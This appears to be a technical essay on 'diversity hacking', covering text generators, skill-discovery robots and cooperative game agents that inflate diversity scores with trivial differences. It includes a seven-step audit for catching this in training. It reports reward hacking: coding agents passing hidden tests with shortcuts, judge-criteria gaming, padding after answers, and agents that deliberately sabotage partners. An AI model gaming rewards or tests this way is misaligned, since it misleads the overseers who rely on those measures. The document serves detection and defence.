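*Narrative Flattening* (2026) notes that work on repeated words and embedding distances does not specify which properties of a story are worth preserving. A team that uses these surface measures still chooses what to preserve, but does so implicitly.

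The reason for wanting variety can often determine which differences count. Engineers sometimes run several versions of a program so that one will work when another fails. For them, two versions that fail on the same inputs are duplicates, even if their algorithms have nothing in common. A programming teacher might want different algorithms even if none of them ever fails. Both can also test a measure of variety independently, the engineers by counting shared failures and the teacher by checking whether students learn a new technique.

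A purpose doesn't always give such a clear answer. NoveltyBench's rule depends on what would benefit a user, but the researchers labelled the pairs themselves, and the paper leaves open how much variety users want. Someone who asks for the best car to buy may prefer the same recommendation every time.

When the purpose fits several definitions, a team can measure with a narrow one and a broad one and check whether the finding holds under both. R-Zero's growing repetition, for example, appeared under both.

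### Why good calibration can fail during training

Calibration gives a measure's average error on one collection of text. Training a generator against the measure changes the text it produces, favouring outputs on which the measure is wrong.

Suppose that only 5% of rewordings pass as new solutions during calibration, and that passing adds 0.1 to the reward. With a KL penalty of weight 0.01, the optimal generator multiplies the odds of those rewordings by about 22,000, which raises their share of all rewordings from 5% to 99.9%. The unchanged measure is then wrong about nearly every rewording the generator produces. Real training may stop well short of that optimum, but it moves in that direction.

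In Tevet and Berant's test, the word measure did better than guessing partly because wording and content were linked. Training can also break that link, because a generator rewarded for new words can produce them without a new idea.

An experiment in *Creative Priming* shows both the benefit and the limit of rewarding embedding distance. Albalak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give answers that were good and far apart in embedding space, then used NoveltyBench's classifier to sort 64 answers per prompt into classes. The average number of classes rose from 18.1 before training to 37.1, so by this measure the reward produced real variety.

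They then added a second reward for distance from the original model's answers. The average distance between the new answers rose further, from 0.26 to 0.34, but the number of classes fell to 33.4 and quality dropped from 87.5 to 77.3. The margins of error for the two class counts overlap, so the fall in classes may not be real, but the extra distance brought no visible gain in distinct answers.

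Style may explain part of this, because this training method consistently produced terse answers. For one prompt about time travel, the trained model wrote a single line where the original model had written a full paragraph. Terse answers can differ greatly from the original model's without differing from one another in their ideas.

Albalak and colleagues measured the distances with a different embedding model from the one in the reward, to guard against overfitting. The second model still showed a gain, but the class count did not. Two embedding models can share a weakness, so a better check on an embedding reward is a measure that works differently, such as a class count or a judge. Its error rates should be recalculated on pairs from the trained generator.

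## Testing behaviour: skills and strategies that differ only in trivial marks

Diversity scores for simulated robots and game-playing agents have to compare behaviour, and they too can respond to superficial differences. Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, imagine a humanoid robot that wiggles a finger at different moments instead of learning different ways to walk. A score that compares whole sequences of movements would count each differently timed wiggle as a new behaviour.

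### Rewarding skills that a classifier can tell apart

Skill discovery trains an agent before it has a task, so that it can later draw on a range of behaviours. In Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues' *Diversity is All You Need* (2018), the method, known as DIAYN, has no task reward at all:

1. At the start of each episode, the training code picks a skill z at random, and the agent keeps it until the end.
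2. A classifier looks at each state s the agent reaches, such as its position and joint angles, and estimates the probability q(z|s) that skill z produced it.
3. The agent earns log q(z|s) − log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of picking that skill. The classifier meanwhile trains to guess better.

On average, this reward is at most the mutual information between skills and states, which is how much a state reveals about the skill. With eight equally likely skills,

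$$I(S;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid S) \le \log 8 \approx 2.08$$

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the skill before seeing the state, and H(Z|S) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The reward has the same ceiling. It is 0 when the classifier assigns the right skill only chance probability, and 2.07 when the classifier assigns it 99%.

Tiny differences are enough to reach this ceiling. In an invented example, a four-legged robot stands still in all eight skills but holds one knee at a different angle in each, from 0 to 35 degrees in steps of 5. A classifier that reads the joint angles can identify every skill, so each receives a reward of nearly 2.08 per step. Eight skills that run in different directions cannot receive more, and they receive less while the runs still look alike. Standing still is also easier to learn, so training tends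 to favour superficial differences, as in other cases of diversity hacking.

Eysenbach and colleagues themselves warn that a slight difference in states is enough to make skills distinguishable but not meaningfully diverse. They therefore also reward random actions, so that skills have to move further apart to stay recognisable. This noise sets a minimum size for the differences but doesn't affect their kind. If it moves the knee by only one degree, the classifier can still distinguish skills whose knee angles differ by five.

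Their own results were better than this example suggests. A simulated half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds and do flips, and a four-legged "ant" learned to jump and walk along curves.

*Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reports a different result on the ant. With each skill described by a list of continuous numbers instead of chosen from a fixed set, DIAYN learned only to strike postures. On both the ant and the half-cheetah, the first and last states of an episode were closer together than those of an agent acting at random. In another test, the half-cheetah had to jump hurdles using eight separate DIAYN skills. Its score was lower when the skills had been trained for two million episodes instead of 500,000.

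Both sets of results can be right, because many different sets of skills reach the maximum and training tends to find the easiest, which may depend on the set-up.

The postures come close to the definition of diversity hacking. The skills are easy to tell apart, the robot stays in place in all of them, and the comparisons with a random agent and with shorter training suggest that optimisation removed the movement. However, there is no task reward, so whether the postures count as hacking depends on the kind of behaviour the designer wanted to vary.

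### Paying for distance

One fix is to give the classifier only the robot's position on the ground. The classifier then can't distinguish postures held in one place, so the agent has to travel. But someone has to choose the position coordinates by hand, and the agent is no longer rewarded for learning flips or turns.

Park and colleagues' method, LSD, instead makes the reward grow with the change in state:

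$$\text{reward} = \bigl(\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0)\bigr)^{\top} z \quad\text{where}\quad \|\phi(x)-\phi(y)\| \le \|x-y\|$$

The states s₀ and s_T are the first and last of an episode. The learned map φ places every state in the same space as the skill z, and the agent earns reward by moving across the map in the direction of z. The condition on the right, called a Lipschitz constraint, prevents small changes in state from becoming large distances on the map. If z has length 1, an agent that ends in a posture 0.3 away from the starting state earns at most 0.3, while one that runs to a state 20 away can earn 20.

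With LSD, the ant travelled far in almost every direction and covered more ground than with any of the six earlier methods, even when those methods used hand-chosen coordinates. Given 16 separate skills, the ant learned five ways of travelling, six rotations, three postures and two flips. LSD's half-cheetah also got better at the hurdles with longer training. Adding LSD's constraint to DIAYN's reward did not produce large movements, because that reward still did not grow with distance.

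A distance reward can also be positive when every skill does the same thing. Suppose each of eight skills has a code with a 1 in its own position and 0 in the other seven, and the agent always runs to the same spot at distance D. If the map places that spot along the first skill's axis, the first skill gets D and the others get nothing, for an average of D/8. Park and colleagues prevented this by replacing each 0 with −1/7. The codes then sum to zero, and so do the eight skills' rewards for running to the same spot.

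LSD measures distance by subtracting the numbers that describe one state from those that describe another. This works poorly for camera images, where a large change in pixels can mean little. *METRA*, by Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), instead uses temporal distance, the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. Its reward has the same form, but its constraint keeps consecutive states at most 1 apart on the map. To get far across the map, the agent has to reach states that are many steps away.

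In a comparison with 11 earlier methods, only METRA learned to travel in varied directions from camera images, with both a four-legged robot and a humanoid. The researchers then froze the skills and trained a controller to choose among them to solve five new tasks. METRA's skills scored best or nearly best on all five. These scores measure usefulness better than ground covered does, because METRA already rewards something close to ground covered. For the same reason, a hurdle test is more independent evidence than a test of reaching distant places.

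### What a poor choice of distance still allows

With a distance reward, the choice of distance determines which behaviours count as the same. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) writes LSD, METRA and a third method as one formula in which only the distance changes. The third uses a "controllability-aware" distance, which *SCALAR* (2026) describes as favouring rare transitions.

Rewarding travel can produce skills that use the same gait in different directions. METRA's map is meant to cover directions of running, not every leg pose, so a designer who wants different gaits could get eight skills with the same one. When Park and colleagues gave LSD's ant three to five continuous skill dimensions, it still mostly learned to travel, and some skills even went in the same direction as others.

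Temporal distance can also make an important difference look small. Distance on METRA's map is the same in both directions, so it cannot exceed the number of steps in the shorter of the two journeys between a pair of states. Suppose a robot can knock a vase off a table in one step and nobody can put it back together. The map has to place the intact and broken vases within 1 of each other, while opposite ends of an empty room that takes 50 steps to cross could be 50 apart. The METRA paper acknowledges that its distance may be too restrictive where actions are hard to reverse and suggests using one that depends on direction.

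More recent methods add information about which differences matter. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) describes an approach that converts states into text descriptions and compares them by embedding distance. This could distinguish a broken vase from an intact one, but it brings back the weaknesses of text embeddings. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) has each skill control particular variables while limiting side effects on the others. This stops an incidental change from making a skill look new, provided the designer picks the right variables.

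Researchers still disagree about why the distance methods work. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) treats information-based and distance-based methods as separate classes. But *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) describes an analysis by Zheng and others that interprets METRA as a form of mutual-information skill learning. If that analysis is right, the objection to DIAYN applies to how it measures and rewards information, not to mutual information in general.

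### Partners who play badly on purpose

Two agents that train together in a cooperative game settle on a convention, such as who fetches the onions in the cooking game Overcooked. Researchers want agents with many conventions, because an agent that has encountered only one may fail to cooperate with a person who uses another.

Comparing actions is a poor way to find new conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) describes two Overcooked teams that divide the work identically and differ only in the routes they walk. A score based on actions treats them as different, but a player from one team can join the other with no loss in performance. The paper therefore uses cross-play, which pairs agents trained separately. A high cross-play score means that the second convention adds little to the first.

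Using cross-play in the reward gives the second agent a new way to cheat. Its reward is its score with a copy of itself minus its score with the earlier agent. It can do well by keeping the old convention and adding what Sarkar and colleagues call a handshake. In their example, one player puts a plate in an odd place. If the other player is a copy, it picks up the plate and the two cook normally. If the plate isn't picked up, the first player sabotages the game. The table gives invented scores for three possible second agents.

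| Second agent | With its copy | With the earlier agent | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old convention | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| New convention | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Old convention with a handshake | 19 | 0 | 19 |

The handshake strategy loses one point but still wins easily. The sabotage is deliberate only in the sense that the agent's actions depend on who its partner seems to be.

Cui and colleagues observed sabotage in Hanabi, a card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. Players give each other limited hints and try to stack the cards of each colour in order. A perfect score is 25, and a team that plays three wrong cards scores 0. The researchers took four existing agents and trained new ones to differ from each. The baseline method reversed the reward in the quarter of training games played with the existing agent. Their own method is called ADVERSITY.

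The table compares two agents trained to differ from Rank Bot, which prefers hints about card numbers. The last row is an average over three agents per method.

| Test | Baseline | ADVERSITY |
|---|---|---|
| Score with a copy of itself | 23.70 | 24.33 |
| Score with Rank Bot | 0.00 | 2.21 |
| Score with Color Bot, which prefers colour hints | 1.09 | 19.84 |
| Score with Clone Bot, trained on human games | 0.80 | 9.95 |
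| Score with an agent that avoids arbitrary signals | 0.52 | 20.57 |
| Cards played per game despite being known to be wrong, with Rank Bot | 2.36 | 0.06 |

An agent with a real new convention should play better with some partners than with others. The ADVERSITY agent does, but the baseline agent fails with everyone except its copy. The score with Rank Bot alone is misleading, because by that measure the baseline agent looks slightly more different than the ADVERSITY agent. Baseline agents also caused 2.67 of the three lost lives per game, while ADVERSITY agents caused 1.42, or about half.

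The count of knowingly wrong cards can miss sabotage. Baseline agents trained against Color Bot had the lowest count, 1.14, partly because a colour hint often leaves it unclear whether a card is playable. Those agents played cards blindly instead, which is bad play but does not count as knowingly playing a wrong card.

Hanabi only partly matches the invented example, though. Sabotage produced the low cross-play scores, but the baseline agents had also changed their conventions, as Cui and colleagues found when they compared how agents responded to their partners' moves.

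### Hiding the partner's identity

ADVERSITY removes the information an agent needs for a handshake. At each move, the training code chooses at random whether the partner is the earlier agent or a copy. It then draws a new set of hidden cards and treats the game so far as if that partner had been playing all along. Either partner can therefore appear after the same history, so the agent cannot use that history to decide when to sabotage. The method needs a lot of computing power and hidden information that the code can redraw.

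Sarkar and colleagues designed "mixed-play" as a remedy for games where players can see everything. The first part of an episode randomly combines moves from games with a copy and games with the earlier agent. At a random moment, without notice, the partner becomes a copy for the rest of the episode, and only this second part counts towards the reward. Normal cooperation may therefore come right after a failed handshake, so an agent that responds to the failure with sabotage loses points.

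The test used Balance Beam, a game in which two players on a line of five spaces try to land on the same space. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. The first agent behaved much like a hand-written partner that favoured the right, so a useful second agent would play well with one that favoured the left.

| Weight of mixed-play | With a copy | With the first agent | Games with the first agent in which a player steps off | With the left-leaning partner |
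|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 1.128 |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 1.272 |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 1.384 |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 1.232 |

Without mixed-play, the second agent again had the best diversity score, −0.392, because it sometimes stepped off the line. It was also the worst match for the left-leaning partner, which was not used in training. Too much mixed-play brought back the old convention, and at a weight of 1 the second agent followed exactly the same path as the first in 24% of games.

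They also tested CoMeDi with 25 people in Overcooked. For each training method, they produced a set of conventions and then trained one agent to handle all of them. In a ring-shaped kitchen, CoMeDi's agent averaged 3.68 points, compared with 2.48 for the version without mixed-play and 2.24 for an agent trained on conventions with different actions. This is strong evidence that CoMeDi's conventions were useful, because the people played no part in the diversity score.

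### Sabotage after the repair

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, found that mixed-play does not always stop sabotage. In a small Overcooked kitchen called the cramped room, CoMeDi agents scored 220 when paired with copies of themselves and 2 when paired with each other. In recordings, agents stood in front of the plate dispenser so that their partner could not finish a dish.

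In a coin-collecting game, they also penalised both players 0.1 for every step that either spent in one corner. An agent that differs only in preferring another colour of coin has no reason to go there. CoMeDi's agent learned to enter the corner when paired with the earlier agent, and received a large negative score.

Their remedy requires each agent's strategy to be the best reply to at least one possible partner. During training, each agent plays with a helper agent and tries to raise its own score. The helpers learn to play in ways that steer the agents towards different strategies, and the researchers discard the helpers after training. The agents themselves are never rewarded for lowering a partner's score.

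In the cramped room, agents trained this way scored 240 both with their copies and with each other. That is the worst possible diversity score, but it is probably correct. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this kitchen has very little room for different conventions. Sarkar and colleagues' good results came from the ring-shaped kitchen, where players have to coordinate to avoid bumping into each other. Pressure for low cross-play may therefore do most harm when no real alternative exists and agents can lower cross-play only through sabotage.

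### Judging behaviour by its effects

A designer can catch many of these failures by checking whether two behaviours have different effects in a task defined independently of the diversity score. For skills, the designer could freeze them and test whether a controller can use them to clear hurdles or turn to a given angle. Eight postures would help little with either task, even if a classifier could easily tell them apart.

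Training has already pushed down a new partner's score with the earlier agent, so that score cannot serve as the test. Unfamiliar partners are a better test, particularly if some are close to the new convention and others are far from it. Swapping partners mid-game can test for handshakes. The tester starts two games from the same position, with a cooperative partner in both, and changes only whether the earlier signal took place. If the agent cooks in one game and blocks the plates in the other, it is responding to the signal.

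A trivial difference in strategy can have a large effect on the score when the partner can't adapt. Lauffer and colleagues trained an agent to find weaknesses in a fixed Overcooked agent that scored 240 when paired with a copy of itself. The new agent brought the joint score down to 4.6 by walking round the kitchen anticlockwise. The fixed agent relied on clockwise movement, and each agent waited for the other to get out of the way. A person would adjust to the new route in seconds, but a test with only this partner would count it as a major new strategy. The test therefore needs at least one partner that can adapt.

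A behaviour can also have a real effect but be of little use. Sarkar and colleagues checked which of CoMeDi's eight conventions best matched the situations that arose with people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Of the situations that clearly matched one convention, 50% matched the first, 25% the third and 15% the eighth. Three of the eight conventions almost never came up.

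## Checking a training run step by step

Testing a finished agent with new partners or new tasks reveals a fault. A team can also check a generator for diversity hacking during training. The seven steps below apply to text, molecules and behaviour.

The steps use an invented example in which a generator writes maths exercises from one fixed prompt. Its main reward is for clear exercises of the right difficulty, and a diversity term adds reward for wording unlike the rest of the batch. At each check, the team samples exercises until 200 have passed the main reward's test. It then counts how many clusters those 200 form by wording (surface clusters) and by solution method (solution clusters). Before training, they form 150 surface clusters and 90 solution clusters.

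### 1. Fix a held-out content measure

Before training starts, the team calibrates a content measure on labelled pairs and writes down the cut-off, the sampling temperature and the number of outputs per check. A team that chooses these after seeing the results can often find a cut-off that makes the run look good.

The measure has to stay out of the reward and out of smaller decisions. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a system can exploit a flawed score without any training, by selecting among outputs or editing a prompt. A team that tries thirty settings and keeps the one with the best content score has optimised against that score, so it needs another measure for the final check.

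A held-out measure can miss diversity hacking if it responds to the same surface features as the reward. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) rewards variety in genre, style, tone and named entities. It uses word-based and embedding scores only for evaluation, because a generator trained on them could exploit them. The embedding distance improved after training, which is somewhat reassuring. But a generator that moved one plot from comedy to horror and renamed the characters would probably raise both the reward and the held-out scores, so a measure of plot would be a better check.

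Even a good held-out measure can share a weakness with the reward. *EvilGenie* (2025) tests whether coding agents cheat on programming problems, using visible tests and a second set hidden from the agent. It reports three cases in which Claude Code, running Sonnet 4, passed both sets with a shortcut that did not solve the problem in general. The test cases covered the possible inputs too unevenly to expose the shortcut.

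### 2. Log both scores during training

If a content measure costs too much to run on every batch, the team can run it at fixed intervals, on the same outputs as the score being optimised. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rubric Dropout* for the quality of medical and scientific answers. Their reward came from GPT-4o-mini, which marked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much, both marked answers to questions outside the training data.

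In a medical run with an 8B model, the scores from GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge rose together until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. Yang and colleagues treat this divergence as the sign of hacking and ignore the size of the gap. A judge that is always 20 points too generous creates a gap from the start but cannot make one score fall while the other rises. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors could also change as the generator changes, so they checked which criteria GPT-4o-mini was wrongly crediting.

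In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) took only the criteria that the training judge had just started to mark as met at each checkpoint, and asked three other models whether the answer met them. With a weak training judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine. With a strong one, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A team can adapt this to diversity by taking the outputs that the surface measure counts as new since the last check and measuring what share belongs to an old solution cluster.

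When outside judges are too expensive, Mahmoud and colleagues use the generator's own probabilities. They show it the marking criteria, sample answers, and measure how much less probable those answers become without the criteria. In all four main runs, this measure correlated with the three judges' score at 0.91 to 0.97. It needs written criteria for a good answer, and a term that only compares wording does not supply them.

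*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) automates the comparison with a detector that tracks accumulated reward against performance on the true objective. This works only where someone can measure that objective.

Both diversity counts should include only outputs that pass the main reward's test. d'Aliberti and colleagues show why with a formula for the expected number of distinct correct solutions in K attempts:

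$$\mathbb{E}[D_K]=\sum_c\bigl[1-(1-Pq_c)^K\bigr]$$

Suppose a generator's attempts are correct with probability P = 0.2, and its correct answers are split evenly between two solutions. Training raises P to 0.8, but one solution now accounts for 90% of the correct answers. Over eight attempts, the expected number of different correct solutions rises from 1.14 to 1.49, even though the generator now relies mostly on one. The chance that two correct answers use different solutions is a better guide here, because it falls from 0.5 to 0.18. This chance is 1 − Σq_c², where q_c is the share of correct answers that use solution c.

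At the end of the invented run, the 200 exercises form 190 surface clusters and 22 solution clusters. Wahi recommends reporting the two scores separately, along with how much the gap between them has changed since the start. The gap was already 60 before training, because the same method can appear in several wordings, and it has grown to 168. The surface score has stopped tracking the solutions, but the log cannot show why. The main reward might have removed all 68 lost solutions even without the diversity term.

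A training run can have a problem even if its content score does not fall. Wahi describes a case in which a revised prompt copied a judge's preferred vocabulary. The judge then approved 80.0% of explanations, up from 23.1%, while the system's precision at finding defects stayed the same.

### 3. Compare each round with the whole history

A generator can produce the same 22 solutions in every round. To detect this, the team pools the outputs from all rounds, clusters them, and counts how many solutions are new in the latest round. After five rounds of 22 solutions each, the pool could contain anywhere from 22 to 110 distinct solutions. Li and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they measured R-Zero's growing share of duplicates.

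The duplicate rate can rise just because the history grows. Comparing every round with a random sample of, say, 1,000 earlier outputs removes that effect, though it may miss copies of rare outputs. Once the team has computed the embeddings, comparing each round with both the full history and a sample takes little extra work.

It also helps to plot how quickly variety grows with sample size. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) does this for ideas from language models. One method reached the spread of the baseline's full pool after an average of 7.4 outputs, and another after 23.6.

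This step matters most when outputs accumulate, as training questions and bug reports do. It matters less when a generator solves problems for users, because reusing an earlier method is not a problem in itself.

### 4. Read the nearest pairs

The nearest pairs within a solution cluster are usually obvious repeats, and reading them shows what the generator changes between them. The nearest pairs from different clusters are the ones the measure barely counted as different. If many of these use the same method, the true number of solutions is below 22. The team should also read the least similar pairs within each cluster, in case the measure has merged different methods.

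Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model trained to test other models scored well on traditional diversity metrics but often relied on relatively few tactics (*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

A repeat that the measure scores as different won't appear among the nearest pairs, so the team should also draw 30 outputs at random and have someone sort them by method without knowing which run they came from. If 200 exercises are spread evenly over 22 solutions, about 18 of the sample's 435 pairs should match, compared with about 3 if there are 90 solutions. An uneven spread produces more matches. A sample this small gives only a rough estimate, but the estimate doesn't depend on the measure.

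### 5. Strip names, numbers and padding, then count again

The team replaces names and numbers with neutral labels, removes padding, and repeats the surface count. In the example, the count from before training falls from 150 clusters to 118, so most of that variety did not depend on names, numbers or padding. The count from after training falls from 190 clusters to 44.

Removing one feature at a time shows how the generator passes the filter. Suppose the team starts with 190 clusters. Replacing the names with neutral ones leaves 165, doing the same with the numbers leaves 80, and removing padding leaves 44. That would mean the generator is mostly changing numbers. The order of the steps affects these figures, because an exercise with both a new name and a new number stays in a separate cluster until the team has replaced both.

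Padding is harder to identify than a name. The team can delete one sentence from an exercise and check whether a solver still gets the same answer. But some exercises include irrelevant facts on purpose, to test whether a student can ignore them, and this rule would delete those facts too. Replacing numbers can also hide real differences, as it would with R-Zero's divisibility questions.

A large drop is good evidence of restyling or padding, but a small drop is weaker evidence of real variety because stripping doesn't remove rephrasing. Formatting can cause the same problem, so d'Aliberti and colleagues convert answers from commercial models to a standard format before grading them.

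### 6. Run a control without the diversity term

The control run starts from the same model and uses the same data, settings and number of training steps, but with the weight of the diversity term set to zero. Only this step separates a loss of diversity caused by the main reward from a gain in surface variety caused by the diversity term.

| 200 exercises | Surface clusters | Solution clusters |
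|---|---|---|
| Before training | 150 | 90 |
| After training with the term | 190 | 22 |
| After training without it | 60 | 20 |

In the control (last row), the main reward alone reduces the number of solutions from 90 to 20, so the diversity term did not cause the loss of 68 solutions in the run that used it. Compared with the control, the term added 130 surface clusters and 2 solutions. This is diversity hacking, because optimising for the term produced most of the gap between the cluster and solution counts. Removing the term would not bring back the lost solutions, but the surface score would then reflect their loss.

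Other control results would change the verdict, even though the run with the term still ends at 190 surface clusters and 22 solution clusters.

| Control: surface clusters | Control: solution clusters | Effect of the term | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | +130 surface, +2 solutions | The term buys wording and hides a loss that the main reward caused |
| 60 | 70 | +130 surface, −48 solutions | The term buys wording and causes 48 of the 68 lost solutions |
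| 60 | 5 | +130 surface, +17 solutions | The term slows the collapse, but much of its effect is still on wording |
| 185 | 20 | +5 surface, +2 solutions | The term does very little, and the varied wording has another cause |

The second row resembles Lee and colleagues' run with a reward for wording, and R-Zero may belong in the third. But the last row is not diversity hacking, even if the gap looks bad.

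*LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* includes controls of this kind. It keeps the training problems and settings fixed and removes either the whole diversity reward or one part of it. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows why comparing with the starting model is not enough. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the variety of answers even on questions the model had not solved, so a fall in variety on those questions does not show that a diversity term caused it.

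*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) also trains a version with the diversity reward alone. That version had the highest diversity scores but the lowest accuracy under standard sampling, and its performance collapsed when the researchers sampled for variety. A run like this can expose weaknesses in a diversity term, because nothing else in the reward limits how the generator raises the diversity score. A control run without the term is still needed to show what the main reward does by itself.

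Two runs can make different amounts of progress in the same number of steps. Without the diversity term, the generator might learn the main reward sooner and have more time to collapse. The team should therefore also compare checkpoints at which the two runs have the same main reward. If a second full run takes too much compute, the team can start with a smaller model or a shorter run, though the effect may differ at full scale.

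### 7. Test whether the outputs serve their purpose

If the exercises are meant to teach a second model, the team can train one copy of that model on exercises from the main run and another on the same number from the control. It then tests both copies on problems that neither generator wrote. Equal scores would suggest that the 130 extra surface clusters had no teaching value. A higher score for the first copy would show that the main run's exercises teach better, but the cause could be clearer writing rather than variety. To narrow this down, the team can match the two sets for validity and difficulty.

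d'Aliberti and colleagues use a direct test of whether alternative solutions are useful. They collect eight answers to a problem, remove an option, such as an ingredient from a recipe or a colour from a graph-colouring task, and check whether any of the eight still works. If all eight depended on the missing ingredient, their different wording would be no help. Models trained with their replay method, which rehearses each stored solution equally, were more likely to have a valid answer left.

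The test should not reuse the reward's definition of success. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even with a strong training judge, other judges that used the same criteria preferred the trained model, while judges without the criteria preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise. Similarly, a judge that uses the diversity term's definition of a new exercise will miss whatever that definition leaves out.

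### Sample size, seeds and thresholds

A count from a limited sample misses rare solutions. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, use a correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not yet seen:

$$\hat N=\frac{kn}{n-f_1}$$

Here n is the number of outputs, k is the number of clusters, and f₁ is the number of clusters with exactly one output. f₁/n estimates the chance that the next output will be new. Suppose 50 of the 90 solution clusters before training contain a single exercise. The next exercise has an estimated 25% chance of using a new solution, and the estimated total number of solutions is 120. If 6 of the 22 clusters after training contain a single exercise, the chance is 3% and the estimated total is about 23. The generator has probably lost more solutions than the difference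 of 68 between the raw counts.

The formula fails when every output has its own cluster and is unreliable close to that point. With 190 surface clusters among 200 exercises, at least 180 contain one exercise, so the estimated total is at least 1,900. The surface count cannot exceed 200, so it has little room to grow.

These estimates describe only the solutions the generator is likely to produce, which may be far fewer than the task allows. When d'Aliberti and colleagues took 512 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol for each of 32 Python problems at each difficulty level, they found between one and four solutions per problem on average, although the problems had several hundred.

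A difference of 2 solutions between two runs could easily be chance. The team should repeat both runs with several random seeds, which change the sampling and the order of the data. Suppose five pairs of runs give differences of 2, 12, −8, 6 and −2 solution clusters. The average is still 2, but the 95% interval is about −7 to 11. The differences in surface clusters are 130, 121, 138, 126 and 135, with a 95% interval of about 122 to 138. The term clearly adds surface variety, but its effect on solutions could be a small gain, a small loss or nothing.

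When a generator answers many prompts, the choice of prompts adds further uncertainty. d'Aliberti and colleagues estimate it with a bootstrap, in which they repeatedly draw a new set of problems from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the result. The team should calculate variety separately for each prompt and then average, because repeated prompts would artificially lower a count of clusters across all the outputs.

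The clustering threshold can change the result as well. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports results for both fine clustering, which keeps finding new items, and coarse clustering, which soon runs out of them. The team can do the same, using the same thresholds for every run:

| Threshold | Solution clusters with the term | Solution clusters without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | 70 | 38 |
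| Chosen before training | 22 | 20 |
| Coarse | 9 | 9 |

In these invented results, the term has a large effect only at the fine threshold. Either it produces small but real variations in method, or rewording is affecting the content measure. Reading pairs of outputs that the fine threshold separates but the chosen threshold merges would show which.

### When a task has only one good solution

Low variety is a false alarm if the task has only one good solution. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts tasks into eight types according to what should vary. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" allows different answers, but "Name the largest Spanish-speaking country" does not. A maths problem may have one correct answer but several ways to reach it.

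People also judged whether pairs of answers differed in a meaningful way. Across all the task types in the study, word-based diversity correlated with these judgements at 0.63 and embedding diversity at 0.78. For questions with one correct answer, the correlations were only 0.25 and 0.43. Each task type had just 15 pairs, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that surface scores can be especially misleading where no real variety is possible. Language-model judges given what should vary in each task type had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the human judgements overall.

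To find out whether good alternatives exist, the team can write a few by hand and score them with the main reward. If they score as high as the generator's usual solution, the task has good solutions that the generator is not using. If they score lower, someone who knows the field has to decide whether they are worse or the reward undervalues them. Each check can also include problems with a known number of solutions, such as a graph with six valid colourings. If variety falls on those problems too, the generator is probably producing less variety in general.

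When a task has only one good solution, training with the diversity term might produce 190 surface clusters and 1 solution cluster, while the control might produce 60 surface clusters and 1 solution cluster. The term still rewards restyling, but no solution has been lost. Raising its weight would only produce more restyling or push the generator towards worse solutions, so the team should switch the term off for that task.

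## Designing the reward so that surface variation does not pay

When a team finds that restyling or padding earns reward, it has to change the reward. Most changes researchers have tried stop one trick but still reward another.

### Padding after a correct answer

*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* introduces DQO, which adds an embedding-based diversity bonus to ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers used it to train a small maths model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school problems. At first, the main reward came from checking only the final answer.

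The model learned to give the correct answer and then keep writing. In one problem, Gretchen has 70 gold coins, 30 more than her silver coins, and the model has to find the total. It correctly answered 110, then added a multiple-choice question about the last digit of 5¹ + 5² + … + 5²⁰⁰⁵ and began to solve it. The checker ignored the extra text, so adding it carried no penalty, but the text changed the embedding of the whole response.

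The researchers tried to repair this by multiplying the diversity bonus by the similarity between the prompt's embedding and the response's, so that text unrelated to the prompt would get a smaller bonus. But the model switched to padding that looked related. In one answer, it correctly worked out that Bobby's lunches and breaks add up to 5 hours, then made up a second problem about how long he walks his dog. The repair measured whether the text stayed on topic, and repeating the name and including more minutes to add up were probably enough for that.

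The padding disappeared when a reward model that scores the whole response replaced the answer checker. The paper reports this as an observation and gives no rate of padding before or after. With the reward model, DQO solved 91.2% of problems within ten attempts, compared with 87.9% for training without the bonus, and first-attempt accuracy was about the same. The remaining variety therefore seems to have been useful. The paper lists the need for a reward model as a limitation, because reasoning tasks usually rely on answer checkers.

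A simpler rule might have been enough to stop this trick. The response about Bobby contains two marked final answers, 5 and 14, so a checker that rejects any response with more than one marked answer would have caught it. A team could also measure diversity only on the text before the first final answer. Neither rule would stop a generator from putting the padding before the answer.

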